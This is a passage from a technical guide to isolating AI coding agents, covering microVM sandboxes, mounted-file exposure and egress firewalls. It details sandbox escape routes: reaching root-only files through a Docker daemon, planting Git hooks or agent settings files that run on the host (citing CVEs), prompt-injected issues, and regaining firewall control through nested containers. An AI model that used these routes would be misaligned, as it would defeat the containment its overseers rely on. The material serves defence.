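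The separation also weakens if the virtual machine has too many connections to the outside. Lisichkin's agents, for example, read a user's whole home directory through the virtual machine that Docker Desktop runs on a Mac. A virtual machine for one agent needs access to one project at most.

### Docker Sandboxes

Docker Sandboxes is Docker's product for running coding agents in microVMs. According to Docker's *Isolation layers*, each sandbox has its own kernel and its own Docker Engine. Running `sbx run claude` in a project directory starts a microVM, shares the directory with it and runs Claude Code inside. When Claude Code starts the services in a Compose file, the sandbox's own daemon creates their containers.

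On the laptop, `docker ps` shows neither these services nor the sandbox. Two sandboxes can't communicate directly or share images. The files in the microVM survive a restart, but when Ana deletes the sandbox, she also deletes its images, containers and installed packages.

The agent runs as an ordinary user but can become root with `sudo`. Docker says it relies on the hypervisor for isolation and doesn't try to restrict the agent inside the microVM. This is sensible because the agent needs those powers to install packages and build images. But the agent could also use them to switch off any safeguard that runs in the microVM, so the proxy that checks its outgoing connections runs on the laptop.

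Docker's *Why MicroVMs* (April 2026) explains why the company wrote a new virtual machine monitor (VMM). Firecracker, the best-known software for running microVMs, was developed for cloud computing and needs Linux with KVM, the hypervisor built into the kernel. Docker's VMM uses the hypervisor that each operating system already has: Hypervisor.framework on macOS, Windows Hypervisor Platform on Windows and KVM on Linux. A team whose laptops run different operating systems can therefore use the same sandbox on all of them.

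Docker's design supports the claim that taking over the inner Docker daemon isn't enough to take over the laptop. Docker goes further, saying that its goal was "the strongest agent isolation in the market" and that an agent trying to escape "hits a wall". That depends on whether the new VMM can withstand a skilled attacker, and the VMM has been in use for much less time than Firecracker, which runs Amazon's Lambda service.

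Descriptions of the product go out of date quickly. When TechTarget's *NanoClaw AI agents find a home in Docker Sandboxes* appeared in early 2026, the sandboxes were an experimental feature of Docker Desktop. In April, Docker launched a version that works without Docker Desktop. The table compares Docker's blog post of May 2026 with its documentation of that November:

| Feature | May 2026 | November 2026 |
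| --- | --- | --- |
| Agent's account | Root | Ordinary user with `sudo` |
| Project directory | Always shared with the laptop | Shared, copied into a private clone, or left out |
| UDP, which some network services use instead of TCP | Blocked, with no way to allow it | Off by default, with an experimental option to turn it on |
| Where sandboxes run | On the user's computer | On the user's computer or in Docker's cloud |

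The cloud version is the largest change. In April, Docker argued for its own VMM partly on the grounds that "coding agents don't run in the cloud". Help Net Security's *Docker introduces OCI-based Kits to package agents and their guardrails* (2026) reports that by September Docker was offering to run them there. A cloud agent runs on a microVM with 1 to 16 virtual processors and can keep working after its user shuts the laptop. Docker says that the isolation and policies are the same as on a laptop, but it documents the cloud version's behaviour and limitations separately, so a user who moves an agent there should check which local settings still apply.

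### What stays outside the microVM

Docker's April post says that there is "no path back to the host", by which it means the laptop. Its documentation is more careful and describes several. Apart from the workspace, and a folder of agent skills that some agents share with the laptop by default, these are the main ones:

| Opening | When it exists | What code in the sandbox could do | What closes it |
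| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Local MCP servers | When the user registers one | Use whatever functions the server offers on the laptop | Not registering servers with broad powers |
| Forwarded SSH agent | By default | Log in or sign data as the user | Turning forwarding off |
| Clipboard | By default, for writing text | Leave a harmful command for the user to paste | Checking the clipboard before pasting |
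| Commands on the laptop | When the user approves them | Benefit from a command that runs with the user's privileges | Reading the list and refusing |

MCP servers are programs that give an agent extra tools through a standard called the Model Context Protocol. A local server registered through Docker's gateway runs on the laptop and uses the laptop's daemon to start any containers. If Ana registers a server that can create containers with any settings, her agent has much the same power as it would with a host-socket mount, even though the sandbox's private Docker Engine is working as designed. A server that only searches documentation is much less risky.

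An SSH agent is a small program, unrelated to AI agents, that holds a user's SSH keys and uses them on request. The keys never enter the sandbox, so an attacker can't copy them and use them later. But any process in the sandbox can use the forwarded SSH agent to authenticate or sign something. A malicious package might push code to another of Ana's repositories, if the network rules let it connect. A coding agent that only edits code and runs tests doesn't need forwarding, so turning it off by default would be safer.

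Code in the sandbox can write text to the user's clipboard but can't read text that the user has copied, and reading images requires a separate setting. This keeps the code from reading a copied password, but it can still put text on the clipboard that the user might paste into a terminal without looking.

The approved commands come from sandbox environment files, which can list commands for setting up a sandbox or fetching a credential. Docker shows the user these commands and asks permission before running them on the laptop. The NVIDIA team's warning about approval prompts applies here too.

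A microVM also does not limit what an agent does with access it is supposed to have. Help Net Security's *Nono* (2026) notes that an agent with too many permissions "still holds every key it was handed". If Ana puts a production database password in the sandbox so that the agent can investigate her slow query, a mistaken command can delete the real orders.

### Kata Containers, Firecracker services and full virtual machines

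Docker Sandboxes suits a single developer with a laptop. On a Kubernetes cluster, Kata Containers does a similar job by replacing runc and starting each pod in its own small virtual machine. Because it accepts the same requests as an ordinary container runtime, the team doesn't have to rewrite its pod configuration. Red Hat sells a version as OpenShift sandboxed containers.

With Kata, Ana's pod could keep its agent container and its privileged docker:dind sidecar. They would share the virtual machine's kernel, so a privileged container started by the agent would take over the pod's virtual machine rather than the node. Tuist's build pods get the same benefit from their microVMs.

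A runtime can pass the node's devices to a privileged container, and with Kata this could put the node's disk inside the virtual machine. Containerd's `privileged_without_host_devices` option prevents this. Even with this option set, the privileged pod would need an exception from the cluster's pod security rules.

Several companies rent out microVMs for agents by the hour or second. E2B runs its sandboxes on Firecracker, and Northflank offers a choice of Kata and gVisor, according to Pillar Security. The customer doesn't have to maintain virtualisation software, and an attacker who escapes the sandbox reaches the provider's server, which holds none of the customer's SSH keys. That server may also hold other customers' sandboxes, so the customer relies on the provider to keep them apart. The source code also has to leave the customer's machines.

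Some hosted coding agents use full virtual machines. GitHub's Copilot coding agent normally runs on GitHub's standard build machines, which are virtual machines that are deleted after one job. They come with an ordinary Linux system and Docker installed, so the agent can build images without the special setup a container needs. A full virtual machine provides isolation comparable to a microVM's. Docker argues in its April post that general-purpose virtual machines start slowly and use more resources. This matters if a developer opens many short sessions a day, but much less if an agent takes an issue from a queue and works on it for half an hour.

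### Start-up time, memory and nested virtualisation

Pillar Security gives start-up times for two hosted services, and Docker gives rough figures for its own. Docker's May post also repeats the numbers in Firecracker's specification.

| System | Isolation | Start-up time | Who gives the figure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Daytona | Container on a shared kernel | About 90 ms | Pillar Security |
| Firecracker | MicroVM | 125 ms | Firecracker's specification, quoted by Docker |
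| E2B | MicroVM (Firecracker) | About 150 ms | Pillar Security |
| Docker Sandboxes, cloud | MicroVM | "Low hundreds of milliseconds" | Docker, in its announcement |
| Docker Sandboxes, laptop | MicroVM | "Seconds" | Docker |

None of these measurements is independent, and the companies may not be timing the same thing, since a machine can finish booting before its Docker daemon is ready. Even so, the gap between Daytona and E2B is only about 60 milliseconds, which a user won't notice at the start of a session in which the agent downloads PostgreSQL and runs tests for an hour. Docker reaches a similar conclusion in its May post but adds that the delay becomes noticeable for someone who creates dozens of sandboxes a minute.

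Firecracker's specification also lists a memory overhead of less than 5 MB per microVM, but that covers only Firecracker itself. Each agent's virtual machine needs more memory for its own kernel and Docker daemon, as well as for the database and the tests. On a 16 GB laptop, memory probably limits the number of agents sooner than start-up time does.

Work inside the microVM can run at close to normal speed. In Docker's May post, a member of the company's programme for outside experts describes building the same image for his blog in two places. The build took 1 minute 45 seconds with his usual Docker installation and 1 minute 29 seconds in a sandbox. He attributes the difference to normal variation between runs and concludes that the microVM adds "essentially zero overhead". But he was using a Mac, where an ordinary Docker build also runs in a virtual machine. Because he compared two virtual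 machines, the result is weak evidence of the overhead on Linux, where Docker can run without one.

The same test turned up a compatibility problem. One of the blog's dependencies assumed that the kernel used 4-kilobyte memory pages, but the sandbox's kernel used 16-kilobyte ones. The build produced all 354 of the blog's web pages and then reported a failure, and he needed half an hour to find out why. An agent that met the same error might start changing code that was correct. The evidence on Docker's own blog therefore shows that its April claim, "There is no tradeoff", is too strong.

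MicroVMs are harder to run when the outer machine is itself virtual, as most rented cloud servers are. A microVM needs the processor's virtualisation features, which the cloud provider's hypervisor already controls, so the provider has to expose them inside the rented machine. This is called nested virtualisation. Not every provider or machine type offers it, and it can be slower because two hypervisors have to handle some operations.

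The usual alternative to nested virtualisation is to rent a whole physical server, known as bare metal. Athena Intelligence does this on Amazon's cloud for its agent sandboxes, according to microsandbox, the open-source microVM project whose software it uses. This makes sense for a company with enough agents to fill a server, but it is expensive for a team with two or three. A small team without nested virtualisation might do better with gVisor, which doesn't need it, or with a hosted service.

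Idle time can also add to the cost of hosted services, because an agent spends much of its time waiting for the model to answer or the user to reply. Cloudflare's *Agents have their own computers with Sandboxes GA* describes a service that puts idle sandboxes to sleep, wakes them when a request arrives, and bases its prices on the processor time they actually use.

### Comparisons and official advice

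*Sandboxing AI Coding Agents* (Amiet, November 2026), written for the Swiss security company Kudelski Security, compares Docker Sandboxes with nono, Microsandbox and OpenShell. The four tools work in two different ways, one of which is to run a separate kernel for each sandbox. Microsandbox, like Docker Sandboxes, does this and runs on macOS, Linux and Windows.

The other two restrict the agent through the kernel it already uses. On Linux, nono uses Landlock, a kernel feature that limits which files a process can open for as long as the process runs. NVIDIA's OpenShell combines Landlock with a seccomp filter and sets up a local Docker gateway, according to the company's *What is the best tool for sandboxing an AI coding agent* (2026). That page, which is marketing for OpenShell, calls it the best tool for the job.

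Landlock's limits apply to the agent and the programs it starts, but not to the host's Docker daemon, which was already running. A tool like nono therefore has to block the Docker socket, so an agent that needs Docker has to use another daemon, such as the one a microVM provides.

In *AI Insight #5* (September 2026), TNG Technology Consulting tested four sandboxes that run on a shared kernel: Claude Code's built-in sandbox, nono, and two of its own tools, one of them based on a Docker container. The company tried six kinds of attack on a fake application with a file full of API keys. None of the sandboxes blocked every attack, though the company considers all four better than no sandbox. It didn't test a microVM, but a separate kernel wouldn't have hidden the keys if the agent's workspace contained them.

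In the Red Hat article *Layered sandboxing for AI agents*, Geiger (2026) recommends combining both approaches for this reason. OpenShift sandboxed containers protect the node's kernel, while OpenShell limits what the agent can do inside its virtual machine. This seems a good combination for an agent with access to something valuable, as long as the agent can't use root to switch off OpenShell's restrictions.

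Official and institutional advice is also moving towards stronger isolation. NVIDIA's security team advises separating the sandbox's kernel from the host's with a microVM, a Kata container or a full virtual machine. Dartmouth's *Securing Agentic Workflows* gives the university's developers the same advice, which it lists as "strongly recommended" rather than mandatory.

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published interim advice on AI agents in August 2026. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*, the NCSC recommends robust sandboxes for higher-risk uses and warns organisations not to rely only on a model's built-in safeguards. Professional Security's *NCSC, comments on agentic AI* instead reports that the NCSC recommends always using a robust sandbox.

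The NCSC also ranks ways of isolating an agent's computing, from no isolation, where the agent runs alongside other work, to dedicated hardware, according to DIGIT. A microVM on Ana's laptop would fall between the two, because it still shares the processor and memory chips with everything else she runs. The NCSC warns that agents may themselves find and exploit weaknesses in these controls, so it doesn't treat any sandbox as certain to contain them.

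It also says that an organisation should be able to stop an agent immediately. This is easier with a virtual machine than with a host-socket mount, because stopping the virtual machine also stops the agent's daemon and every container it started. With a host-socket mount, containers that the agent started through the host's daemon keep running after the agent's own container stops.

### When a plain container is enough

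Many organisations still use ordinary containers, and for some work this is reasonable. HMCTS's *Agentic Coding*, the guidance for developers at the courts service of England and Wales, requires them to run agents in a dev container so that the agents can't reach other workspaces, and to keep reviewing the code thoroughly and running automated tests. A dev container works on any machine that has Docker, and most developers know how to use one.

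In its May post, Docker recommends microVMs only for agents that work unsupervised, although it would benefit from selling them to everyone. It considers a tightly restricted container sufficient, but only if a developer reviews each step the agent takes. The same author admits that during his own project he had stopped checking individual changes and was only looking at whether the blog worked.

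Plain containers make the most sense when the agent doesn't need Docker. Suppose Ana wants help with a text-processing library whose tests use no database. Her agent can work in an unprivileged container with no Docker socket and no passwords, and an attacker would need a kernel flaw to escape. If the tests later need PostgreSQL, adding the "docker-in-docker" Feature to her dev container would make the container privileged and remove most of that protection. Where microVMs are supported, using one would then probably be less trouble than making a nested daemon safe.

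## What can an agent reach through mounted files?

Most users of a microVM share a project directory with it, because the agent needs the code and the user needs the result. The hypervisor doesn't protect that directory, so the agent can read its files and usually change them. Some of those files later run on the host. If the agent can also use the host's Docker daemon, even the file permissions inside the directory offer little protection.

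### How a daemon gets around file permissions

Suppose Ana hasn't moved to a microVM yet and still runs her agent in a container. The agent runs as user 1000, which is also Ana's user ID on the host, and she has bind-mounted /home/ana/shop at the same path. The agent can edit her source code because the host gives it the same file permissions as Ana. The directory also holds backup/orders.sql, a copy of the real orders that a nightly job writes as root. Only root can read that file, so the kernel blocks the agent from opening it.

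An agent with access to the host's daemon can read the backup anyway:

1. It asks the daemon for a container that runs as root and mounts /home/ana/shop.
2. The daemon mounts the directory without checking whether the agent could have opened the files in it.
3. The process in the new container is user 0. Without a user namespace, the host's kernel treats it as root, so it can read the backup, change it or delete it.

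The new container doesn't have to be privileged, because DAC_OVERRIDE, one of the 14 default capabilities, lets root bypass file permissions. A privileged sidecar daemon gives the agent the same access, because root in the sidecar is also root on the node. A build running as root can also accidentally leave files in the workspace that Ana can't edit.

Different settings change what the new container can do:

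| Set-up | Can it read the backup? | Can it change Ana's source code? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Host's daemon, no user mapping | Yes | Yes |
| Host's daemon with userns-remap | No, container root is host user 100000 | No, unless she lets other users write to it |
| Rootless daemon under Ana's account | No, container root is host user 1000 | Yes |
| Host's daemon, with the agent's own mount read-only | Yes | Yes, through a second mount |
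| Daemon in a virtual machine, workspace shared read-only | Only if the program that shares the files can read it | No |
| Separate copy of the workspace, with no access to the original | Only if the copy includes it | Only in the copy |

A request can turn off userns-remap for a single container, so the userns-remap result depends on who writes the request, and a filter has to block that setting too.

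The read-only mount fails because the option applies only to one container's view of the directory. Docker makes bind mounts writable by default, so the agent can request the same directory again without the read-only option. A nested daemon can only pass on its own container's mounts, but root in a privileged container can make a read-only mount writable again unless a user namespace prevents it. With a virtual machine, the host program that shares the files can enforce the restriction where the agent can't change it.

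### No mount, direct mount or private clone

Docker Sandboxes offers three ways to give an agent a project, which differ mainly in how its work gets back to the user:

| | No mount | Direct mount | Private clone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Project files it can read on the host | None | Everything in the directory | Everything under the repository's top directory |
| Project files it can change on the host | None | Everything in the directory | None |
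| How work returns | The agent pushes a branch to a Git server, or the user copies files out | Edits appear on the host immediately | The user fetches a branch and merges it, or the agent pushes one |
| Work lost when the user deletes the sandbox | Anything not pushed or copied | None in the directory | Anything not fetched or pushed |

Users can easily choose the wrong mode by accident. According to Docker's *Usage*, `sbx run` without a path mounts the current directory directly, while `sbx create` without a path mounts nothing. Docker says that with a direct mount, "there is no boundary between the agent's edits and your host filesystem".

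In clone mode, the sandbox mounts Ana's repository read-only and makes its own clone from it. The agent edits and commits in the clone. When it finishes, Ana fetches its branch, and her own files don't change until she checks out or merges that branch. She can also run several agents on the same repository at once without one agent changing the branch another has checked out.

Until version 0.54.0, released on November 16, 2026, Ana's Git client fetched the agent's commits through a local network port that required no authentication, according to Docker (2026), so other accounts on the same computer could have read the repository and its history. The client now fetches through a socket that only her account can use. A compatibility setting for some Git clients restores the unauthenticated port, so that setting is best left off on a shared computer.

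Clone mode covers only the main workspace. If Ana adds a second directory, such as a library that several projects use, the sandbox mounts it directly, so the agent can change it. Adding `:ro` to the path makes the directory read-only.

A Git worktree, a second working directory attached to the same repository, is a compromise between a direct mount and a clone. The agent's edits appear on the host immediately but stay out of Ana's main directory. Docker's *Use Git with sandboxes* notes that the agent can't commit or check the status of its changes because the sandbox doesn't contain the main repository, so Ana has to do both herself.

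Other agent systems offer a similar choice. OpenClaw's *Workspace access* describes a setting with the values "none", "ro" and "rw". For some guest sandboxes, OpenClaw reduces "rw" to "ro" regardless of the configuration, and the guest works in a separate directory.

### Hard links and .env files

Hard links can give an agent access to files that appear to be outside a direct mount. A hard link is an additional name for an existing file. If a file in /home/ana/shop is a hard link to a file elsewhere on the disk, the agent can read and change that file through its name in the workspace. Docker Sandboxes doesn't follow symbolic links that lead out of the workspace, since those contain a path it can check. A hard link contains no path, and Docker says its filesystem policies don't block this access because they check only the workspace path.

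A project can contain hard links for ordinary reasons. The JavaScript package manager pnpm, for example, can save space by linking packages from one central store into every project. An agent that edits a linked package while debugging could change it in all of Ana's projects. The agent shouldn't be able to link to an outside file itself, because it would need access to that file first. So Ana can look for files with more than one link before she mounts the directory, and either replace them with copies or use clone mode. Clone mode stops the agent from changing the linked file but not from reading it.

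A read-only mount can also expose .env files, where many projects keep passwords and API keys. Developers usually list .env in .gitignore so that Git doesn't upload it, which also keeps it out of Ana's private clone. But the sandbox makes that clone from a read-only mount of her whole working directory, including ignored files, so the agent can open .env there.

The same applies to .git/config, which sometimes contains a password inside a remote server's address. Docker says credentials in this file "stay on the host", but it also says every file under the repository's top directory is readable in the sandbox. The first statement probably means only that the clone has its own configuration. Docker also copies the addresses of remote servers into the clone, so a password in an address may be copied too.

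Some tools can hide individual files. *Container backend*, a guide for the agent container tool workmux, shows how to cover .env with an empty read-only mount. This keeps the project's layout the same, but it protects only the files that the user thought to list. It also fails if the agent can ask the host's daemon for a new mount of the directory.

Moving the secrets out of the project is more reliable. NVIDIA recommends injecting them, which keeps them out of the agent's environment. In Docker Sandboxes, a proxy on the host adds API keys to outgoing requests, so the keys don't have to enter the microVM. The proxy doesn't help with a database password that the application has to read from a file. For her tests, Ana can give the PostgreSQL container a throwaway password that doesn't give access to anything else.

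### Files that run later

An agent can also affect the host without reading a secret or leaving its sandbox. Suppose the agent reads an issue that contains injected instructions while it is speeding up Ana's slow query:

1. It improves the query and also adds a Git hook, a script that Git runs automatically at certain moments. The hook is in the workspace, where the agent is allowed to write.
2. Ana looks at the output of `git diff`, which shows the new query. The hook doesn't appear, because Git keeps hooks in its own .git directory.
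3. She commits the change, and Git runs the hook on her laptop with her permissions.

The hypervisor, the kernel and the Docker daemon have all worked correctly. Docker lists several kinds of file that can cause this with a direct mount:

| File | What makes it run | Where it runs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Git hook | A commit, a push or another Git command | Ana's laptop |
| Makefile or package.json script | A build or an installation | Ana's laptop |
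| CI workflow, which defines automated builds and tests | A push to the Git server | The build machine, often with credentials for releasing software |
| Editor task, such as .vscode/tasks.json | Opening the project | Ana's laptop |
| Agent settings, such as .claude/settings.json | Starting an agent outside the sandbox | Ana's laptop |

Docker advises users to treat changed files like a pull request from an untrusted contributor and to inspect Git hooks separately. `git diff` also leaves out untracked files, so an editor task that the agent just created is easy to miss.

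NVIDIA's security team says that an agent must not be able to change its own configuration files anywhere, including in the workspace, even with the user's approval. The user has to edit these files by hand. The rule covers hooks, MCP server settings and instruction files such as CLAUDE.md, since hooks and the commands that start MCP servers often run outside the sandbox. NVIDIA adds that a poisoned hook configuration in a shared repository can affect everyone who clones it.

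This is good advice for files that an agent rarely needs to change. It would be hard to apply to package.json, which the agent edits whenever it adds a dependency, or to a Makefile when the build itself needs fixing. A human still needs to review those files.

Two flaws with CVE numbers show how this protection can fail:

- **Cursor before version 2.5** didn't properly protect Git's settings and hooks. MITRE's *CVE-2026-26268* (2026) says that an agent under the influence of injected instructions could change them, and that Git would then run the commands outside the sandbox without any action by the user.
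- **Claude Code before version 2.1.2** protected one of its settings files but not another, settings.json, if that file didn't exist when the sandbox started. According to MITRE's *CVE-2026-25725* (2026), code in the sandbox could create the missing file and add a hook, which ran with the host's privileges when the user restarted Claude Code.

As of February 2026, neither record listed any known exploitation. The second flaw is easy to repeat in a home-made sandbox, because a read-only mount can protect a file only if the file already exists. Making the whole settings directory read-only avoids the problem.

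*The Week of Sandbox Escapes* (Cohen, Lisichkin and Fogel, 2026) lists seven findings in four coding tools, including the Docker socket problem that Lisichkin found. In four of the others, the agent wrote a file that a trusted program later used: a Python interpreter inside the project, Git's own data, a hook configuration and an editor task. Cursor fixed the first three. The fourth was in Antigravity, Google's code editor for agents, and Google gave it a lower rating because it considered the attack difficult. All three researchers work for Pillar Security, which sells a product that watches for trusted programs using files written by agents, but the fixes suggest that the problem is real.

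A private clone removes part of the risk. Git doesn't transfer hooks when Ana fetches a branch, so a hook in the clone stays there. Git does transfer build files and CI workflows, but in a commit she can read before merging. If the agent can push its own branches, a CI workflow may run before anyone has looked at it. Requiring approval before workflows run on the agent's branches prevents that.

Even a perfect review of configuration files doesn't cover the application, which is also code the agent wrote. If Ana starts the shop on her laptop to try the new query, that code runs with her permissions. She can run it in the sandbox instead and open it in her browser through a published port.

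### Host directories that undo the isolation

A project directory is a fairly small thing to lose. Some other directories give an agent so much that the rest of the sandbox hardly matters:

| Directory on the host | What the agent could read | What it could do if the mount is writable |
| --- | --- | --- |
| /etc | System settings and, as root, password hashes | As root, add user accounts or scheduled jobs that the host will run |
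| The user's home directory | SSH keys, cloud credentials and every other project | Change the files that run when the user opens a terminal |
| /var/lib/docker | As root, other projects' databases and the passwords in their containers' settings | As root, alter those databases or the files of running containers |

Mounting the Docker socket belongs in the same group, since the agent can then request any of these directories.

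People are most tempted to mount the home directory, because then they don't have to configure Git, package managers and the agent again. An agent that runs as user 1000 has the same permissions there as Ana, so it doesn't need root access. According to NVIDIA, an attacker who can write to the home directory can add commands to `~/.zshrc` that run automatically in each new terminal, change addresses in `~/.gitconfig` or `~/.curlrc` so that private data goes to the wrong server, or put a fake `python` program in `~/.local/bin` for the user to run later.

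Leaving the user's home directory out of the mounts keeps the agent from reading or changing the files in it. According to an @IT report on an August 2026 Docker blog post, changes to ~/.zshrc inside a Docker sandbox disappear when the user deletes the sandbox, and the file on the host stays untouched. Personal agent settings in directories such as ~/.claude also stay on the host, but the agent can still see settings stored in the project.

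Giving a nested daemon the host's /var/lib/docker exposes every volume that the host's daemon stores there and risks corrupting images. A separate volume for the nested daemon avoids both problems.

A mount limited to a narrow directory can later expose more files if somebody replaces that directory with a link to a broader one. Since Docker tightened its checks in November 2026, a sandbox won't restart if a saved mount's path leads to a different directory than before.

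### Stores that several agents share

Caches save time because one job can reuse what another has produced. If both jobs can write to the cache, one agent can also change what the next one runs. Suppose two of Ana's agents share a directory of compiled libraries. A malicious package in the first agent's sandbox alters a library, and the second agent later links it into its program, even though the two sandboxes never communicate directly.

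Package managers often compare a download with a recorded checksum, which can catch some such changes. Compiled results are less likely to have a recorded checksum. It is safer to let a trusted job fill the cache and give agents read-only access, or to keep a separate cache for each project. With a read-only cache, agents have to rebuild anything the trusted job didn't include.

Image caches carry the same risk when agents share a daemon, but not in Docker Sandboxes, where each sandbox keeps its own images.

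Agent skills are folders of instructions and scripts that an agent loads for a particular kind of task. Docker keeps them in a store on the host and shares it between sandboxes. In August 2026, Docker's *Share agent skills* described the store as writable by default and warned that one sandbox could change a skill that another would later run. By November, Docker had made read-only access the default, with "readwrite" and "off" as the other options.

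The new read-only default is safer but has two gaps. A read-only sandbox still loads whatever a "readwrite" sandbox has put in the store, and Docker says an edit to an existing skill takes effect immediately. Sandboxes also keep the access they had when the user created them, so one from August may still be able to write to the store after an upgrade. Ana has to delete and recreate it to remove that access. A changed skill doesn't run on the host by itself, which limits the damage to the sandboxes that share the store.

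Problems from one sandbox session can also carry over to the next. If Ana runs `sbx run claude` in the same directory a week later, she gets the same sandbox, with everything the previous session installed. Saving a sandbox as a template for colleagues copies its files, including any stored passwords, but not mounted workspaces or Docker's own data. Using a fresh sandbox for each task avoids carryover between sessions but requires downloading the images again.

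### Which mounts to narrow first

It makes sense to begin with the mounts that expose the most and are the easiest to do without:

| Step | What it protects | What it costs the developer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Remove the host's socket, /etc, home directory and Docker data | The whole host | Setting up Git, package managers and a separate daemon for the agent |
| 2. Move secrets out of the project | Production systems and paid accounts | Changing how the application finds its passwords, and creating test credentials |
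| 3. Make extra directories read-only | Code that other projects use | Fixing bugs in shared libraries separately |
| 4. Make hooks and agent settings read-only | The host, from some files that run later | Editing those files by hand |
| 5. Make shared stores read-only or turn them off | Other agents | Slower builds, and updating skills from the host |
| 6. Replace the direct mount with a private clone | The working directory and its Git data | Fetching each change, and losing unfetched work if the sandbox is deleted |
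| 7. Mount nothing | All project files on the host | Giving the agent access to a Git server, and pushing work before deleting the sandbox |

The first two steps are worth taking for any agent, since they hardly affect daily work once set up. The sixth affects it more, because Ana no longer sees edits appear in her editor. A Git clone also normally lacks her uncommitted changes and ignored files, so the agent may have to reinstall the project's dependencies. Clone mode requires a Git repository, and she can't switch an existing sandbox to it.

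Docker considers a direct mount suitable when the user works with the agent turn by turn on a single branch, and suggests a sandbox with no mount as the agent works more independently. Without a mount, the agent needs a credential for the Git server if the project is private. That credential should cover only the one repository, because a broader one may let the agent change more code through the server than it could through the mount.

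## What can network policy stop when the agent runs its own containers?

An agent with no mounted files still has to download code and packages, and the connections it uses for this can also carry data out. An egress policy can't prevent an attacker from taking control of the agent, but it can stop the agent from sending out what it has read. NVIDIA's security team considers egress control mandatory, because blocking arbitrary sites also prevents an attacker from opening a remote shell. The policy has to cover the containers the agent starts, which a firewall written for one container can easily miss.

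### From a test container to the outer network

iptables, a common Linux firewall tool, groups its rules into chains. The OUTPUT chain applies to packets that local processes create, INPUT to packets addressed to the machine itself, and FORWARD to packets that are only passing through. Each network namespace has its own chains, so each container does too.

Suppose Ana's agent works in a container with a nested Docker daemon. It starts a test container, and code in there contacts an address on the internet:

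1. The code creates a packet with the test container's address, 172.18.0.2. The packet goes through the test container's own OUTPUT chain, which normally has no filtering rules.
2. The packet arrives at the nested daemon's bridge, in the agent container's network namespace. It is only passing through, so the kernel applies the FORWARD chain there and skips OUTPUT.
3. The nested daemon's rules replace the packet's source address with the agent container's, 172.17.0.2, so that replies can find their way back. Docker calls this masquerading.
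4. The packet leaves the agent's container and reaches the host's bridge. It goes through another FORWARD chain, this time the host's.
5. The host's rules replace the source address again, with the host's own address, and the packet goes out to the outer network.

An allowlist in the agent container's OUTPUT chain restricts the agent's shell. It also restricts image downloads, because the nested daemon is a process in that container. It doesn't affect the packet in step 2, so a container the agent starts may be able to reach a site that the agent's shell can't. Traffic from the commands in a Dockerfile normally takes the forwarded route too, so a malicious package can get around the allowlist during an ordinary build.

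Because of masquerading, traffic from every nested container has the agent container's address by step 4, so the host can restrict the nested containers as a group but can't give the database stricter rules than the web server.

### The firewall in Claude Code's reference container

Anthropic publishes an example dev container for Claude Code with a firewall script. Anthropic's Development Containers page calls it "a working example rather than a maintained base image". The script, *init firewall*, had the same text in Anthropic's repository in September 2025 as in a third-party copy from May 2026. It works like this:

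1. It deletes all existing firewall rules, except those that Docker uses for looking up names.
2. It allows DNS lookups and SSH connections to any address.
3. It downloads GitHub's address ranges, looks up eight other domains, including the npm package registry and Anthropic's API, and puts all these addresses on an allowlist.
4. It allows traffic to the 256 addresses around the container's gateway, which is normally the host.
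5. It sets INPUT, OUTPUT and FORWARD to drop packets that no rule allows, and applies the allowlist to OUTPUT.
6. It checks that example.com is unreachable and that GitHub's API still works.

The script doesn't allow any forwarded traffic, which is safe as long as the container has no Docker daemon. If Ana adds a daemon and it starts after the script, the daemon adds its own FORWARD rules. These accept traffic from its containers before the default applies, so those containers can contact any address. If the script runs last, it deletes the daemon's rules, and the nested containers lose their connection. Restarting the daemon would restore its rules, and the containers could again contact any address. The final check wouldn't detect either problem because it only tests connections from the agent's own container.

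In March 2025, the GitHub user aledbf (2025) proposed giving the script its own chains, including one for forwarded traffic, so that it wouldn't disrupt Docker, but later versions of the script still delete everything.

The script also has gaps unrelated to nested containers. Data can leave through an SSH connection to any server or through DNS lookups. The rules cover only IPv4, so a container with an IPv6 connection needs a second set. Formal's *Sandboxing agentic coding tools is a networking problem*, a vendor's blog post, notes that the script filters by IP address. Many websites share addresses, so allowing one site can allow others, and an allowed site can stop working when its address changes.

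Anthropic warns that if the user has turned off permission prompts, a malicious project can send out anything in the container, including Claude Code's credentials. Anthropic also says users can omit the script and rely on their own network controls.

### Where the rules belong

Anthropic's container has NET_ADMIN to run the firewall, and root with that capability can delete the rules. Claude Code runs there as an ordinary user, but with a nested daemon it can request a container that has NET_ADMIN and shares the daemon's network namespace. Root in that new container can change the firewall for the agent's container. Rules in a network namespace that the agent controls help against mistakes but can't stop an agent that deliberately changes them.

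The rules belong one level further out, where the agent has no authority:

| Arrangement | Where to put the rules | What could still defeat them |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Host-socket mount | The host's firewall, for every container | The agent becoming root on the host through the daemon |
| Privileged nested daemon or sidecar | The host's firewall, or a Kubernetes network policy | The agent taking over the host through the privileged container |
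| Nested daemon in a user namespace | The host's firewall | A kernel flaw |
| Daemon in a virtual machine | A firewall or proxy outside the virtual machine | A flaw in the hypervisor or the proxy |

In the first two rows, network policy doesn't stop a determined attacker, because an agent that can take over the host can also remove the host's rules. A firewall on another machine still applies after a takeover.

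On a host that runs Docker, these rules belong in a chain called DOCKER-USER, which Docker processes before its own rules. Docker's rules accept or reject packets early in the FORWARD chain, so a rule that an administrator appends to the end of that chain comes too late. If the administrator switches Docker to nftables, the rules in DOCKER-USER have to be migrated, according to Docker, and are worth testing again afterward.

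DOCKER-USER covers only forwarded traffic. A packet addressed to the host goes through the host's INPUT chain, so blocking access to the host's services requires a separate rule there. A container that uses the host's network bypasses both chains because its packets go through the OUTPUT chain.

GitHub's *Agentic Workflow Firewall*, for example, puts the network rules outside the agent's container. It runs the agent in one container and Squid, a web proxy that allows only listed domains, in another. GitHub's *AWF (Agentic Workflow Firewall) Usage Skill* says that the host's DOCKER-USER chain enforces the domain restriction for all containers. An agent with access to the host's Docker socket could still weaken that restriction by requesting a container with different network settings.

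The open-source project clawker also keeps enforcement outside the agent's container, which gets no capabilities. Clawker redirects TCP connections to a proxy and DNS lookups to its own server, which returns a "no such domain" response for unlisted domains. Users can run a command to suspend the firewall for a few minutes, which is safer than removing it because they might forget to restore it.

### Network policies apply to a whole pod

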